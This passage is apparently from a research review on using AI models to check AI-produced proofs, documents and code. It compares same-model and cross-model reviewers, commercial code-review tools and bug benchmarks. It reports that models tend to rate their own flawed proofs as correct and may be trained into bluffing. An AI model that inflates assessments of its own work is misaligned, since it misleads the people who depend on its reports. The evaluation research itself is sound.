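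Imbue did not ask the session that wrote the code to review it, and never sent the findings back to that session. The experiment therefore does not show whether the original session would have reviewed the code less well or repaired it more safely.

### Mathematical proofs

Researchers who build proof-writing systems report the same leniency, and several have designed their systems to compensate for it. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked a model to write a proof and assess it in the same response. The model tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They give no figure for the gap, and the verifier had been specially trained to grade proofs, so it differed from the model in skill as well as context.

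They then trained the generator to assess itself honestly. Its reward, for a response in the right format, was:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assigned score × quality of the self-analysis

All the quantities on the right run from 0 to 1. If a proof deserves a score of 0 but the model gives it a perfect score, the accuracy term is 0 and so is the reward. If the model instead reports the failure and explains the flaw well, the reward is 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. After this training, the proofs the model scored highest were much better than its average proof. Training can therefore reduce leniency in the original context.

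Shao and colleagues nevertheless used many separate checks on the hardest problems. The final model wrote candidate proofs, ran 64 analyses of each, and revised them until one proof passed all 64 or 16 rounds had elapsed. This way it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition. The model used the same weights to write and check the proofs, so sharing weights doesn't rule out useful verification, at least in a model trained for it.

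Google DeepMind's Aletheia has separate subagents for writing, verifying and revising proofs. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report that the model found flaws it had missed during generation once they separated its final answer from its earlier reasoning and added suitable prompts. To explain this, they suggest that training may reward a model for bluffing, or that a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong solution look better supported than it is.

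Aletheia scored 93% on 30 olympiad-level proof problems, higher than Gemini Deep Think scored with the same base model at any compute level tested. But Aletheia also revises its solutions and can decline to answer, and Feng and colleagues report no test that changed only the verifier's context. *VeriHarness* (2026) points out that a separate verifier with the same weights has advantages besides a fresh context: it can compare several attempts, concentrate on a single claim and look up evidence for it. Some of those advantages would remain even if the verifier had read the whole production session.

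The proof system QED suggests that a separate call alone may not be enough. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model that wrote and checked a proof in one session tended to accept its own arguments. The earliest attempts used separate calls to the same model, but the verifier still often missed subtle flaws. The finished system gives the verifier only the problem and the proof. It checks the wording of the problem, the citations and the structure before checking each step of the argument.

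In a test with GPT-5.5 as both prover and verifier, this system accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and human experts agreed with all 17. An and colleagues did not compare the early and final designs under controlled conditions, so the more detailed checks may have contributed as much to this result as the separation. With only 17 accepted proofs, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no errors if the system's true error rate among accepted proofs were 16%. The result also does not measure how many sound proofs the verifier rejected.

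Separate verifiers make many mistakes on other tests. *Hard2Verify* (2025) compared how models judged their own mathematical solutions and those of other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at spotting errors in its own solutions. It also accepted its own correct work most often, at 92.86%, compared with 85.09% for GPT-5's correct work. All three models tested spotted errors more easily in the weakest model's solutions, so the difficulty of the errors matters as well as which model made them.

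*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) required verifiers to give a sound reason for rejecting a flawed proof. The best verifier, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did this for 55.8% of the flawed proofs. gpt-oss-120b did it for 32.0%, and approved more than 95% of the sound proofs. Scores were on average 12.3 points higher when only the verdict counted. That gap is another reason to discount the near-perfect result that Khullar and colleagues got from ratings alone.

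### When the production history helps

Some faults are visible only in the record of how an agent did its work. An agent may report that it updated a customer's address when the command had no effect. A reviewer given only the final report can't detect that unless it can inspect the database.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) tested verifiers on such faults, scoring each by the share of faulty runs it flagged minus the share of clean runs it flagged. Two verifiers that normally run without the agent's record scored 0.67 and 0.71 when given the whole record. This brought them closer to the best verifier, Sauron, which searches the record for the evidence it needs, but they were still at least 0.24 behind.

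The whole record did not help much with the subtlest faults. When an agent's claims contradicted the state of the system, the two verifiers scored −0.27 and −0.94, meaning they flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones, while Sauron scored 0.90. For the business-day function, the equivalent would be to let a fresh reviewer look up the original test output when needed, without pasting in the whole afternoon's conversation.

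## Experiments that change the reviewer's model or what it is told

In October 2026, Song tested reviewers from other companies on the same 30 artifacts and 150 planted errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each reviewed every artifact three times with the user's original request and three times without it. Together with the four same-model conditions from the earlier experiment, this makes 10 conditions and 900 reviews. None of the new reviewers saw the conversation that had produced the work.

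### Scores by reviewer

The last row of the table gives the scores for Claude Opus 4.6, the model that wrote the artifacts. These scores come from the subagent and the fresh session. Of the two, only the subagent had the request.

| Reviewer | F1 with the request | F1 without it | Recall with the request | Recall without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% | 32.1% | 38.4% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8% | 29.0% | 24.9% | 29.3% |
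| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0% | 27.0% | 20.0% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.8% | 28.6% | 21.8% | 27.1% |

None of the six cross-model scores differs significantly from the fresh session's 28.6% (p = 1.00 for each after correction for nine comparisons). With only 30 artifacts, the test could easily miss a real difference of a few points, so the result doesn't show that the reviewers are equally good.

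The largest gap between the outside models was 8.3 points, between GPT-5.4 and Flash when both had the request. Its uncorrected p-value is 0.020, and Song notes that it would not be significant after correction. Song also excluded 14 calls that crashed, timed out or returned unusable output. Counting them as reviews that found nothing raises the p-value to 0.071.

The F1 scores don't show how the models differ in recall and precision. With the request, GPT-5.4 found nearly twice as many of the errors as Flash, but its precision was lower, at 28.6% against 35.1%. A user who worries most about missed errors would prefer GPT-5.4, while one with little time to sort through findings might prefer Flash.

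GPT-5.4 caught a larger share of every type of error than the fresh Claude session did. It caught 58% of the false statements, compared with Claude's 48%, and 53% of the contradictions, compared with 37%. It had almost no advantage on missing content, catching 21% to Claude's 19%.

One weakness affects only GPT-5.4, which may have been able to read the list of planted errors. It ran inside Codex, which can open files in its working directory, and Song has no record of which directory that was. None of GPT-5.4's findings mentions the list, but that doesn't rule out access.

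### What a second review adds

Two reviewers with similar scores may still find different errors, which matters to anyone who can afford two reviews. Song therefore combined one artifact-only review by Claude with one by GPT-5.4. Claude's reviews matched 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4's matched 64, with 35 errors in both sets:

56 + 64 − 35 = 85 errors, or 56.7%

Two fresh Claude reviews together matched 64 errors, or 42.7%. The mixed pair matched 14.0 percentage points more, a statistically significant difference (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0, adjusted p = 0.006).

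The mixed pair still fell short of what two reviewers with independent misses would have found:

37.3% + 42.7% − (37.3% × 42.7%) ≈ 64%

That is about 96 errors, 11 more than the pair found. By the earlier formula for two reviewers, the correlation between their misses is about 0.3. Some of that correlation must come from errors that are hard for any reviewer to spot.

The 14-point lead could mean that a different model catches different errors, or that GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer. Two results suggest the second explanation. A single GPT-5.4 review matched as many errors as two Claude reviews together. On the 29 artifacts where no call failed, the mixed pair matched 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 76, a difference of 4.1 points that is not significant (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 10.3). A user could therefore get most of the benefit by running GPT-5.4 twice.

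The remaining 4.1 points may partly reflect which runs were combined, rather than only a difference between models. Claude had the lower average recall, but the mixed pair used its best run. Claude's three artifact-only runs matched 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the mixed pairs ranged from 44.7% to 56.7% depending on the runs combined. The lowest of these is below the 52.4% that two GPT-5.4 reviews reached. Every mixed pair still beat every pair of Claude reviews, which ranged from 30.0% to 42.7%.

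Claude wrote all of the artifacts in Song's experiment. Having GPT-5.4 write half of them would test more clearly whether a reviewer's difference from the writer matters more than its strength. If difference matters more, Claude should be the more useful reviewer of GPT-5.4's work, whereas if strength matters more, GPT-5.4 should be the more useful reviewer of both halves. Song leaves this test to future work.

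Song also tested what happens when the original session has already been asked to check its work. Adding a GPT-5.4 review brought the total to 77 errors found, while asking the original session to check again brought it to 53. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third model to the Claude and GPT-5.4 pair raised the total only slightly, from 85 to 87.

Song measures overlap by dividing the number of errors that both reviews found by the number that at least one found. Overlap was 41.2% for the mixed pair (35 of 85). Averaged over all runs, it was 59.3% for two GPT-5.4 reviews, 46.1% for Claude and GPT-5.4, and 36.5% for Claude and Flash. Low overlap doesn't necessarily mean that a second reviewer is useful. If one reviewer finds 60 errors and another finds 20 of the same 60, the overlap is 33%, but the second reviewer has added nothing. Claude and Flash may overlap least partly because Flash finds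 so few errors.

Song looked for the same advantage in ReaLMistake, a public collection of model responses in which people marked the errors. Two reviews from different models caught only 0.5 percentage points more of the faulty responses than two reviews from the same model (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 2.2). The reviewers were models from early 2024 and only had to say whether a response contained an error, so the result is weak evidence about current models that have to locate one.

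### Code, documents and outdated knowledge

The averages also hide a reversal between kinds of work. The table gives F1 for each category of ten artifacts.

| Artifacts | Claude, fresh session | GPT-5.4 with the request | GPT-5.4 without it | Gemini 2.5 Pro without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 40.7% | 37.2% | 29.8% | 23.4% |
| Technical tutorials | 24.5% | 42.1% | 40.7% | 38.1% |
| Presentation scripts | 20.7% | 15.4% | 25.8% | 25.6% |

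Claude did best on code, but the other models did better on the tutorials, where all six cross-model conditions (30.1% to 42.1%) scored above all four same-model conditions (17.4% to 24.5%). Song suggests that a model understands the structure of its own code, while an outside model brings different expectations to a document. Song did not test either explanation, or whether the reversal was significant.

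Claude leads on code because its precision is higher. Of its findings, 46.9% matched a planted error, compared with 35.6% for GPT-5.4 with the request, which found slightly more of the errors in code (40.0% against Claude's 36.7%).

The scoring program may have exaggerated the reversal. An exact line number is enough for a match, and reviewers are more likely to give one for code than for tutorials. Without one, a match depends heavily on Korean keywords. Many of Claude's first-run reviews were in English, so Claude probably lost more credit on tutorials than on code. Language can't explain the whole pattern, because the other same-model conditions also did poorly on tutorials, and their reviews were mostly in Korean.

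GPT-5.4 also did well in a small fact-checking test. Claude analyzed the claims in 12 news articles that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated, and Song drew up a list of 43 errors from PolitiFact's analyses. Over three reviews of each article, GPT-5.4 found 76.7% of the errors, a fresh Claude session found 55.8% and Flash found 51.2%. At most 15.5% of any reviewer's findings matched a listed error.

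An outside model can also object to correct material that its training didn't cover. For example, it may report that a tool released after its training ended doesn't exist. Song attributed 187 of the 1,995 cross-model false positives (9.4%) to the reviewer's own knowledge, and 136 of these declared a real feature or tool nonexistent. Song produced this count with a keyword search, but did not validate it or run the same search on Claude's reviews. A same-model reviewer should make fewer such objections because it shares the writer's knowledge, but for the same reason it may accept a feature that the writer invented.

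Severity labels are little help in separating correct findings from false positives in cross-model reviews. Cross-model reviewers marked 70.0% of their correct findings as major or critical, but also 54.7% of their false positives. The labels were more informative in same-model reviews, where reviewers marked 54.5% of correct findings and 28.2% of false positives as major or critical.

A reviewer that can look things up depends less on what the model learned in training. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested twelve reviewing systems on 357 errors planted in 30 recent research papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. One system, Skepthical, retrieves the cited papers, checks mathematics with algebra software and runs code to check numbers. It caught far more citation errors than any other system in astrophysics, but did no better than the best single model in machine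 learning, apparently because the models' training already covered that literature well. Claude Code, which can run commands, also caught more mathematical and numerical errors in the astrophysics papers than a single call to Claude.

### How much strong reviewers miss

GPT-5.4 and the Gemini 2.5 models are no longer among the strongest available, but some newer models have been tested as reviewers of research papers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models found nearly all of the first set, so Litvak made the errors harder to find, often by deleting a necessary sentence instead of inserting a false one. In one paper, for example, Litvak deleted the explanation of how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

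GPT-5.5 caught 71 of the 100 errors, the most of any system. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 59, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52 and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 42. Newer models were therefore not always better reviewers, although Litvak warns against reading much into gaps of a few errors. More reasoning had no consistent effect. It raised GPT-5.5's count from 66 to 71, but GPT-5.4 caught 56 errors with high reasoning and 60 without it.

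Running the same model three times found no additional errors, but pooling all the general-purpose models' reviews caught 91 in 100. This result is better evidence for mixing models than Song's comparison, because repeating the best reviewer could not have caught that many. Still, the models often missed the same errors. If the nine model settings Litvak lists had missed errors independently, fewer than 1 in 1,000 errors would have escaped them all, but 9 in 100 did.

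Pooling also leaves a lot to read. Those nine settings produced 3,211 comments on ten papers, about 320 per paper before merging duplicates. Litvak did not measure how many were wrong, used a model to determine which comments matched a planted error, and spot-checked only some of the results.

Adding two commercial reviewing tools raised the total to 93. The seven remaining errors were all omissions. In one, Litvak had removed a paper's statements that its authors registered their plans in advance and reported every measure and exclusion. No system's review included a question about unreported measures, though a careful human reviewer would ask about them.

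Other tests give similar figures. Litvak reports that Nguyen and colleagues planted errors in papers from eight fields for *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), and that their best system found 71.6% of them. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) used 29 real errors by human authors, all in equations or proofs, from 26 mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of them without any special procedure, but models used this way were more likely to accept complicated mathematical claims without examining them closely.

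A plan can be free of errors and still not be worth carrying out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge which AI safety research proposals are worth pursuing. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 prompts that each described a research problem. Ten researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was confident and scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

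Claude Fable 5 picked the researchers' choice in 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Researchers who took no part in the relevant discussion agreed with the choice an estimated 77% of the time. Most other models scored close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at general tasks. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points for each model, so the test can't rank them reliably.

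Fable 5 scored only 48% when set to reason briefly, so a low-effort review of a plan could be nearly worthless even from the best model in the test. Baig and colleagues also found that swapping the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probability of preferring one by as much as 25 points, so when asking a model to choose between two plans, it may help to ask in both orders.

Baig and colleagues say future models could close the gap. On the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different prompts, Fable 5 already picked the same proposal as the researchers 69% of the time.

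The human figure is also questionable. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader pointed out that the researchers, unlike the models, had discussed their judgments. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. One of the paper's authors accepted that "pairs of researchers, after a discussion stage" would more precisely describe who had outperformed the models. Another reader estimated that people had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, too little for a considered opinion. The researchers' choices may therefore be a poor guide to which research would succeed, and a model that disagrees with them isn't necessarily wrong.

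### Whether the reviewer should see the request

Song's results slightly favor withholding the request from the reviewer. Without it, F1 fell 0.2 points for GPT-5.4 but rose 2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 for Flash, and all three models found a larger share of the planted errors. Among the same-model conditions, the subagent had the request and scored 4.8 points lower than the fresh session, which didn't have it.

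Song did not test the three cross-model changes for significance, and the difference between the subagent and the fresh session isn't significant. Flash's gain shrinks to 0.9 points if failed calls count as empty reviews. GPT-5.4's average also includes large changes in both directions. With the request, its F1 was 7.4 points higher on code and 10.4 points lower on presentation scripts.

Song attributes this to reviewers who see the request checking whether the work complies with it and paying less attention to whether the work is sound. Baig and colleagues found something similar when models compared two proposals written for the same prompt. The instructions told the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the prompt, but in 42% of cases their explanations suggested that they had chosen on that basis. When the researchers removed the prompt, accuracy rose by 17 points. However,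 only 18 pairs of proposals shared a prompt, and choosing the better proposal is a different task from finding errors.

The argument for showing the reviewer the user's request is that it can't otherwise notice when a requested feature is missing, as with the public holidays in the business-day function. Song's experiment barely tests this argument, because none of its five error types is a departure from the user's instructions, although missing content comes close. Correctly reporting such a departure would usually have lowered a reviewer's measured precision. Anthropic's advice to report only gaps that affect correctness or the stated requirements also assumes that the reviewer has the requirements.

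A reviewer that has the request can still miss what is absent from the work. GPT-5.4 had the request and found only about a fifth of the missing content. Litvak points to AbsenceBench, a 2025 test in which models did badly at identifying what had been removed from a document, even though they received both the original and the edited copy. A reviewer may do better with a short list of requirements and an instruction to confirm each one, because it then doesn't have to notice the gap unprompted.

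The arguments for withholding the request and for including it concern different errors, so a user who can run two reviews could give the request to only one reviewer. That reviewer would look for departures from the instructions, while the other would look for faults in the work itself. Song didn't test this combination. A user who can run only one review should probably include the requirements if the work has to meet a specification, since a possible gain of two or three points from withholding them doesn't justify failing to check the work against it.

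The wording of a review prompt can matter more than the request for a review itself. *SoundnessBench* (2026) asked models to separate sound research proposals from weak ones, using experts' judgments as the standard. With an ordinary prompt, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B recognized all of the sound proposals but only 5.4% of the weak ones. A more aggressive prompt raised its recognition of weak proposals to 55.6% but lowered its recognition of sound ones to 74.4%. This is an older model that had been approving nearly everything, so a stricter prompt may change a current model's verdicts much less.

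Asking for a different kind of review also changes what a model reports. In a security audit of two programming libraries, Song told three models to look for problems as an attacker, a defender or a software architect. When one model took two of these roles, its findings overlapped by 23% on average. When two models took the same role, their findings overlapped by 15%. Changing the role varied the findings nearly as much as changing the model did, but nobody checked whether the additional findings were real vulnerabilities.

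## Evidence from automated code review in use

Software companies now run AI reviewers on a large share of their code changes. These reviewers normally work outside the session that produced the code, so their use is the largest trial so far of something like fresh-context review. But unlike Song's artifacts, real code changes don't come with a list of their errors, and most published figures don't measure recall.

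### Anthropic's Code Review

In March 2026, Anthropic released Code Review, a service modeled on the one it runs on nearly all of its own code. It reviews pull requests, which are proposed code changes that other developers can comment on before someone merges them into the main code. A review can start when a developer opens the pull request, each time the developer adds code to it, or only on request. The documentation, Anthropic's *Code Review*, describes these steps:

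1. Several agents read the diff and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem.
2. A verification step checks each suspected bug against what the code actually does, to filter out false positives.
3. The system removes duplicates and ranks the remaining findings by severity. It has separate labels for bugs to fix before merging, minor issues, and bugs that were there before the change.
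4. It posts each finding as a comment on the relevant line and adds a summary. It doesn't approve or block the change.

A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average. Teams can add a REVIEW.md file, whose instructions every agent receives as its highest priority.

Anthropic's launch post, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, reports results from several months of internal use. The share of the company's pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% before the system to 54% with it. Much of this rise may be the automated reviewer's own comments. A tool that left one plausible but wrong comment on every pull request would raise the share to 100%. The comparison also has no control group. Anthropic's code output per engineer tripled in a year, which may have left people less time to review and lowered the starting figure.

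The reviewer found issues in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, averaging 7.5 per pull request, and in 31% of those with fewer than 50, averaging 0.5. An average below 1 must include pull requests with no findings, so small changes with any findings had about 1.6 issues on average. Large ones had about 9 if Anthropic calculated both averages the same way. The reviewer reported fewer than 7.5 issues per 1,000 lines on large changes, compared with more than 10 on small ones. Large changes may have fewer problems per line, or the reviewer may miss more of the problems in them.

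Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but they may not have confirmed the rest. In the current product, each comment has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and rating is optional. If engineers rated 50 of 1,000 findings and marked 9 of them wrong, only 0.9% of all findings would be marked incorrect, but 18% of the rated findings would be. The post doesn't include the number of findings engineers rated or the number of bugs the reviewer missed.

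The post also describes two errors that the review caught. One was a one-line change that would have broken a production service's authentication, and its author said they wouldn't have noticed the problem. The other was an old bug in the storage software TrueNAS that kept erasing a cache of encryption keys. That bug was in code next to the change under review, so access to the surrounding code probably mattered at least as much as a clean context.

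### OpenAI's Codex reviewer

OpenAI trained its Codex models specifically for code review and runs the reviewer on every internal pull request. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they deliberately gave up some recall for precision, because developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. They wanted findings that maximize:

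P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

As an invented example, if catching a real bug early saves 60 minutes, checking any finding takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10, then a finding is worth reporting when it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. If a false alarm wastes another 30 minutes instead, for instance because someone tries to fix working code, the threshold rises to about 39%.

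Developers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is better evidence than a lack of complaints, because changing code takes effort. It doesn't prove that the comments were right, since developers sometimes act on harmless suggestions, and Imbue's experiment showed that repairs made in response to review can break working code. Trębacz and colleagues also noticed that fewer merged changes later needed bug fixes. A measured drop would be the best evidence, but they give no figure.

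The Codex reviewer uses the same underlying model as the Codex agent that writes code. It commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a code change, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests. OpenAI considers the reviewer similarly effective on both. The gap could mean that the reviewer is slightly worse at reviewing its own model's code, or that people respond differently to comments on code they didn't write.

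A separate test measured recall on known issues from OpenAI's own code. The reviewer found a larger share of the issues in human-written code than in Codex's, and its recall on Codex's code fell faster when its thinking budget was reduced. This could be because the reviewer tends to miss the same kinds of bugs as Codex, although Codex's remaining bugs may just be harder to find. The test probably overstates recall on both kinds of code because it included only issues that an earlier review model had found and people had confirmed, which left out any bugs the earlier model missed.

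### How often developers act on AI comments

Studies of public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub give very different answers, mainly because they count different things.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects. It counted a code suggestion as adopted if the merged code was closer to the suggestion than to the original code. By this measure, developers adopted 16.6% of the AI agents' suggestions and 56.5% of the human reviewers'. An earlier study, *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), reported that developers addressed 60% of human comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of AI comments, depending on the tool.

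*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates, based on 54,713 AI comments in 341 Python projects. The study counted a comment as resolved when someone marked its thread as resolved on GitHub, which doesn't require changing the code.

| Study | What counts as success | AI comments | Human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* | A developer addressed the comment | 0.9–19.2% | 60% |
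| Zhong and colleagues | The merged code moved toward the suggested code | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Zhong and colleagues | A review of human-written code led directly to a related change | 24.5% | 47.6% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | The author changed the code after the comment | 52.7% | Not reported |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marked the thread as resolved | 54.8% (Codex), 67.2% (Cursor), 72.9% (Copilot) | Not measured |

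In studies that include both human and AI reviewers, developers act on human comments much more often. But the two don't comment on the same things, and a developer can ignore a bot more easily than a colleague who may refuse to approve the change. The AI agents made 88,011 code suggestions and the humans made 25,673, so at the reported rates developers adopted about 14,500 from each group. They had to read more than three times as many suggestions from the agents to find that number.

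An unadopted suggestion may still be correct. Zhong and colleagues sampled 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had drawn a reply. Of these, 28.7% were incorrect, and 16.4% were unnecessary or raised a problem the code already handled. For another 24.0%, the developer fixed the problem in a different way, so the AI reviewer had found a real fault even though its suggestion counted as unadopted.

In the review comments that Cynthia and colleagues studied, developers often replied with information the reviewer lacked. The researchers classified 470 discussions of unresolved comments, and in 114 of them the developer had in fact accepted the comment. Of the other 356, 112 concerned a deliberate design decision, such as preferring a runtime error to silent handling of a missing value, and 67 concerned an incorrect suggestion. A reviewer that hasn't seen the discussion behind the code can be expected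 to miss such design decisions. The sample may not be typical, because only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments received any reply.

Developers' responses also vary somewhat with the type of comment and the recipient's experience. Developers found 75.5% of AI comments useful when the comments included code they could apply directly, and 64.6% when they didn't. In the 2025 study, they addressed 16% of the comments on newcomers' code but 3.3% of those on the most experienced contributors' code. Newcomers may make more of the mistakes that an AI reviewer can spot, or they may be less willing to overrule it.

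Merge rates are a poor measure of review quality. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, found that projects merged 45.2% of pull requests that only bots had commented on, compared with 68.4% of those with only human comments. They suggest that noisy comments contribute to pull requests being abandoned. However, maintainers may never comment on a change that doesn't interest them, which leaves only the bot's comments. A good review of a bad change should also make a merge less likely. Some of the bots were conventional scanners that look for fixed patterns, so the result isn't only about language models.

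For much AI-written code, the realistic alternative to automated review is no review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined agent-written pull requests in popular projects and found no recorded review for 61.4% of them. Of those with a review, 58.8% were reviewed only by other agents. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment, but where nobody did, even a reviewer that catches a modest share of the errors is an improvement.

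### Benchmarks built from real bugs

Researchers measure recall on real code by taking bugs that people eventually found and testing whether an AI reviewer would have caught them earlier. CRBugBench, the benchmark in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, has 1,000 such tasks from 98 public projects. Human reviewers pointed out half of the bugs before the merge. The others got past review, and the researchers traced each later fix back to the change that introduced the bug. The AI reviewer receives the project as it was at the time, along with the change and its title and description, but isn't told that there is a bug.

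Counting only its first five findings, Claude Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found and 64.2% of those the reviewers had missed. Across both groups of bugs, it caught 71.9%, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released five months earlier.

Two other benchmarks give much lower figures. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) traced 174 bugs from a well-known set of Python coding tasks back to the pull requests that introduced them. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) turned 234 comments by human reviewers into automated tests. After each AI review, a coding agent revised the code to address the review's findings, and the review got credit for a human comment if the revised code passed that comment's test.

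| Benchmark | Known problems | Best single result |
|---|---|---|
| *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* | Bugs found before or after the merge | 71.9% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Pereira and colleagues | Bugs found after the merge | 33.7% (GPT-5-mini) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Problems raised by human reviewers | 32.1% (Claude Code) |

The choice of models explains much of the gap between the first two benchmarks. Pereira and colleagues didn't test the newest models, but GPT-5-mini appears in both benchmarks. It caught 33.7% of the bugs in theirs and 33.4% of the comparable post-merge bugs in CRBugBench. The set-ups differ, so the close match is partly luck, but it suggests that one third is an outdated estimate of the share of bugs the best reviewers can find.

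Scores on the third benchmark are low for a different reason. About 82% of its tests inspect the text of the code instead of running it, so they can reject a valid alternative fix. In one case, a human reviewer had asked for a text field with no length limit. Claude Code noticed the same problem but suggested a higher limit, and the revised code failed the test. On the 42 tests that run the code, Claude Code, Codex and the open-source PR-Agent all scored 38.1%, although Claude Code had written four times as many comments as Codex. Together, these three tools and a fourth, Devin, passed 41.5% of the full set of tests.

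Zhang and colleagues read 92 of the tools' comments themselves and judged 84% of them useful. The tools mostly raised valid points that the human reviewers hadn't made. Pereira and colleagues found an even wider gap with Google's Gemini Code Assist. Its comments were useful 78.0% of the time, but it caught only 8.1% of the known bugs. Developers can therefore be satisfied with a reviewer that misses most bugs. For the same reason, we can infer almost nothing about missed bugs from Anthropic's low rate of findings marked incorrect, or from OpenAI's report that over 80% of reactions to its reviewer's comments were positive.

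CRBugBench doesn't measure how many of a reviewer's other findings are false, and Opus 5 reported about six per change. It can also only include bugs that somebody eventually found. Detection fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further tasks from one large company's private code. Only 22.8% of the private bugs were visible in the diff itself, compared with 46.1% of the public ones, and the researchers estimate that this accounts for a fifth of the drop. Some of the rest may be because models saw the public projects, including the later fixes, during training.

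Most benchmarks also test only one round of review. In practice, the author changes the code in response and the reviewer looks again. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tries to reproduce this process with 2,269 review tasks from real projects.

### How much a clean context contributes

None of these studies compares the same reviewer with and without access to the session that produced the code. For most of the code, no such session existed. In Zhong and colleagues' data, 99.4% of the 155,397 conversations that AI agents started were about code from human accounts, although some of those people will have used AI tools to write it. A clean context can't remove a model's leniency toward its own work when a person wrote the code.

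Only 928 of the conversations were AI reviews of AI-written code, and in 94% of these the agent was reviewing its own code. Related changes directly followed 30.9% of these reviews, compared with 24.5% of AI reviews of human-written code. So there's no sign here that an agent's reviews of its own code are useless. But an agent may simply have been acting on its own comments, and the data don't show whether the reviewer had seen the session that produced the code.

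The commercial systems also have advantages besides a clean context, and there is some evidence on what those contribute. Trębacz and colleagues compared reviewers that received only a diff with reviewers that could also search the project and run its code. The second group caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms, and special training improved the results further.

Using several agents seems to help less. In CRBugBench, five multi-agent arrangements of GPT-5.6 Sol raised detection by an average of 2.8 percentage points and cost 3.68 times as much as a single agent. Asking the same model for a more comprehensive list raised detection by 5.3 points at a similar cost, although the same request barely helped Opus 5. Anthropic's verification step could still help, because it is meant to remove false positives, which the benchmark doesn't count.

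Anthropic's local `/code-review` command ran inside the user's conversation until version 2.1.218, when it moved to a subagent. Anthropic says this keeps the review from filling up the conversation. It doesn't present the clean context as a way to catch more bugs.

A pull request can pass on mistaken assumptions from the session that produced the code, even to a reviewer that never saw that session. In one CRBugBench task, from the browser-automation project Selenium, the description and a code comment both stated what a condition was supposed to do. The code did something else, but every model approved it. In another task, Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it. Most misses came after the reviewer had opened the right file. Across six leading models, the reviewer opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of reviews and reported something about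 that file in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%.

These failures are the opposite of the complaints about deliberate design decisions, where the reviewer knew too little about what the developers wanted. A pull request description can help with both problems if it includes the requirements but no assurances that the code is good.

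## Case reports of review at several stages of a task

A pull request description can lead a reviewer to accept a wrong assumption. A wrong plan can do more damage, because later reviewers may judge the work against it. People who run long tasks with AI agents therefore often review after the plan, after each part and before release. Most of what they have learned comes from accounts of single projects, in which nobody repeated the task without the reviews.

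### What each stage can catch

| Stage | What the reviewer receives | Errors it can catch | What a missed error costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the plan | The user's request, the plan and any fixed constraints | Wrong assumptions, missing requirements, features nobody asked for | Rework on every part built from the plan |
| After each part | The part's diff, its requirements and its test results | Bugs in the part, departures from its requirements | Rework on that part and on later parts that use it |
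| Before release | The complete work, the original request and a running copy | Contradictions between parts, missing features, faults that appear only in use | Harm to users, as well as the rework |

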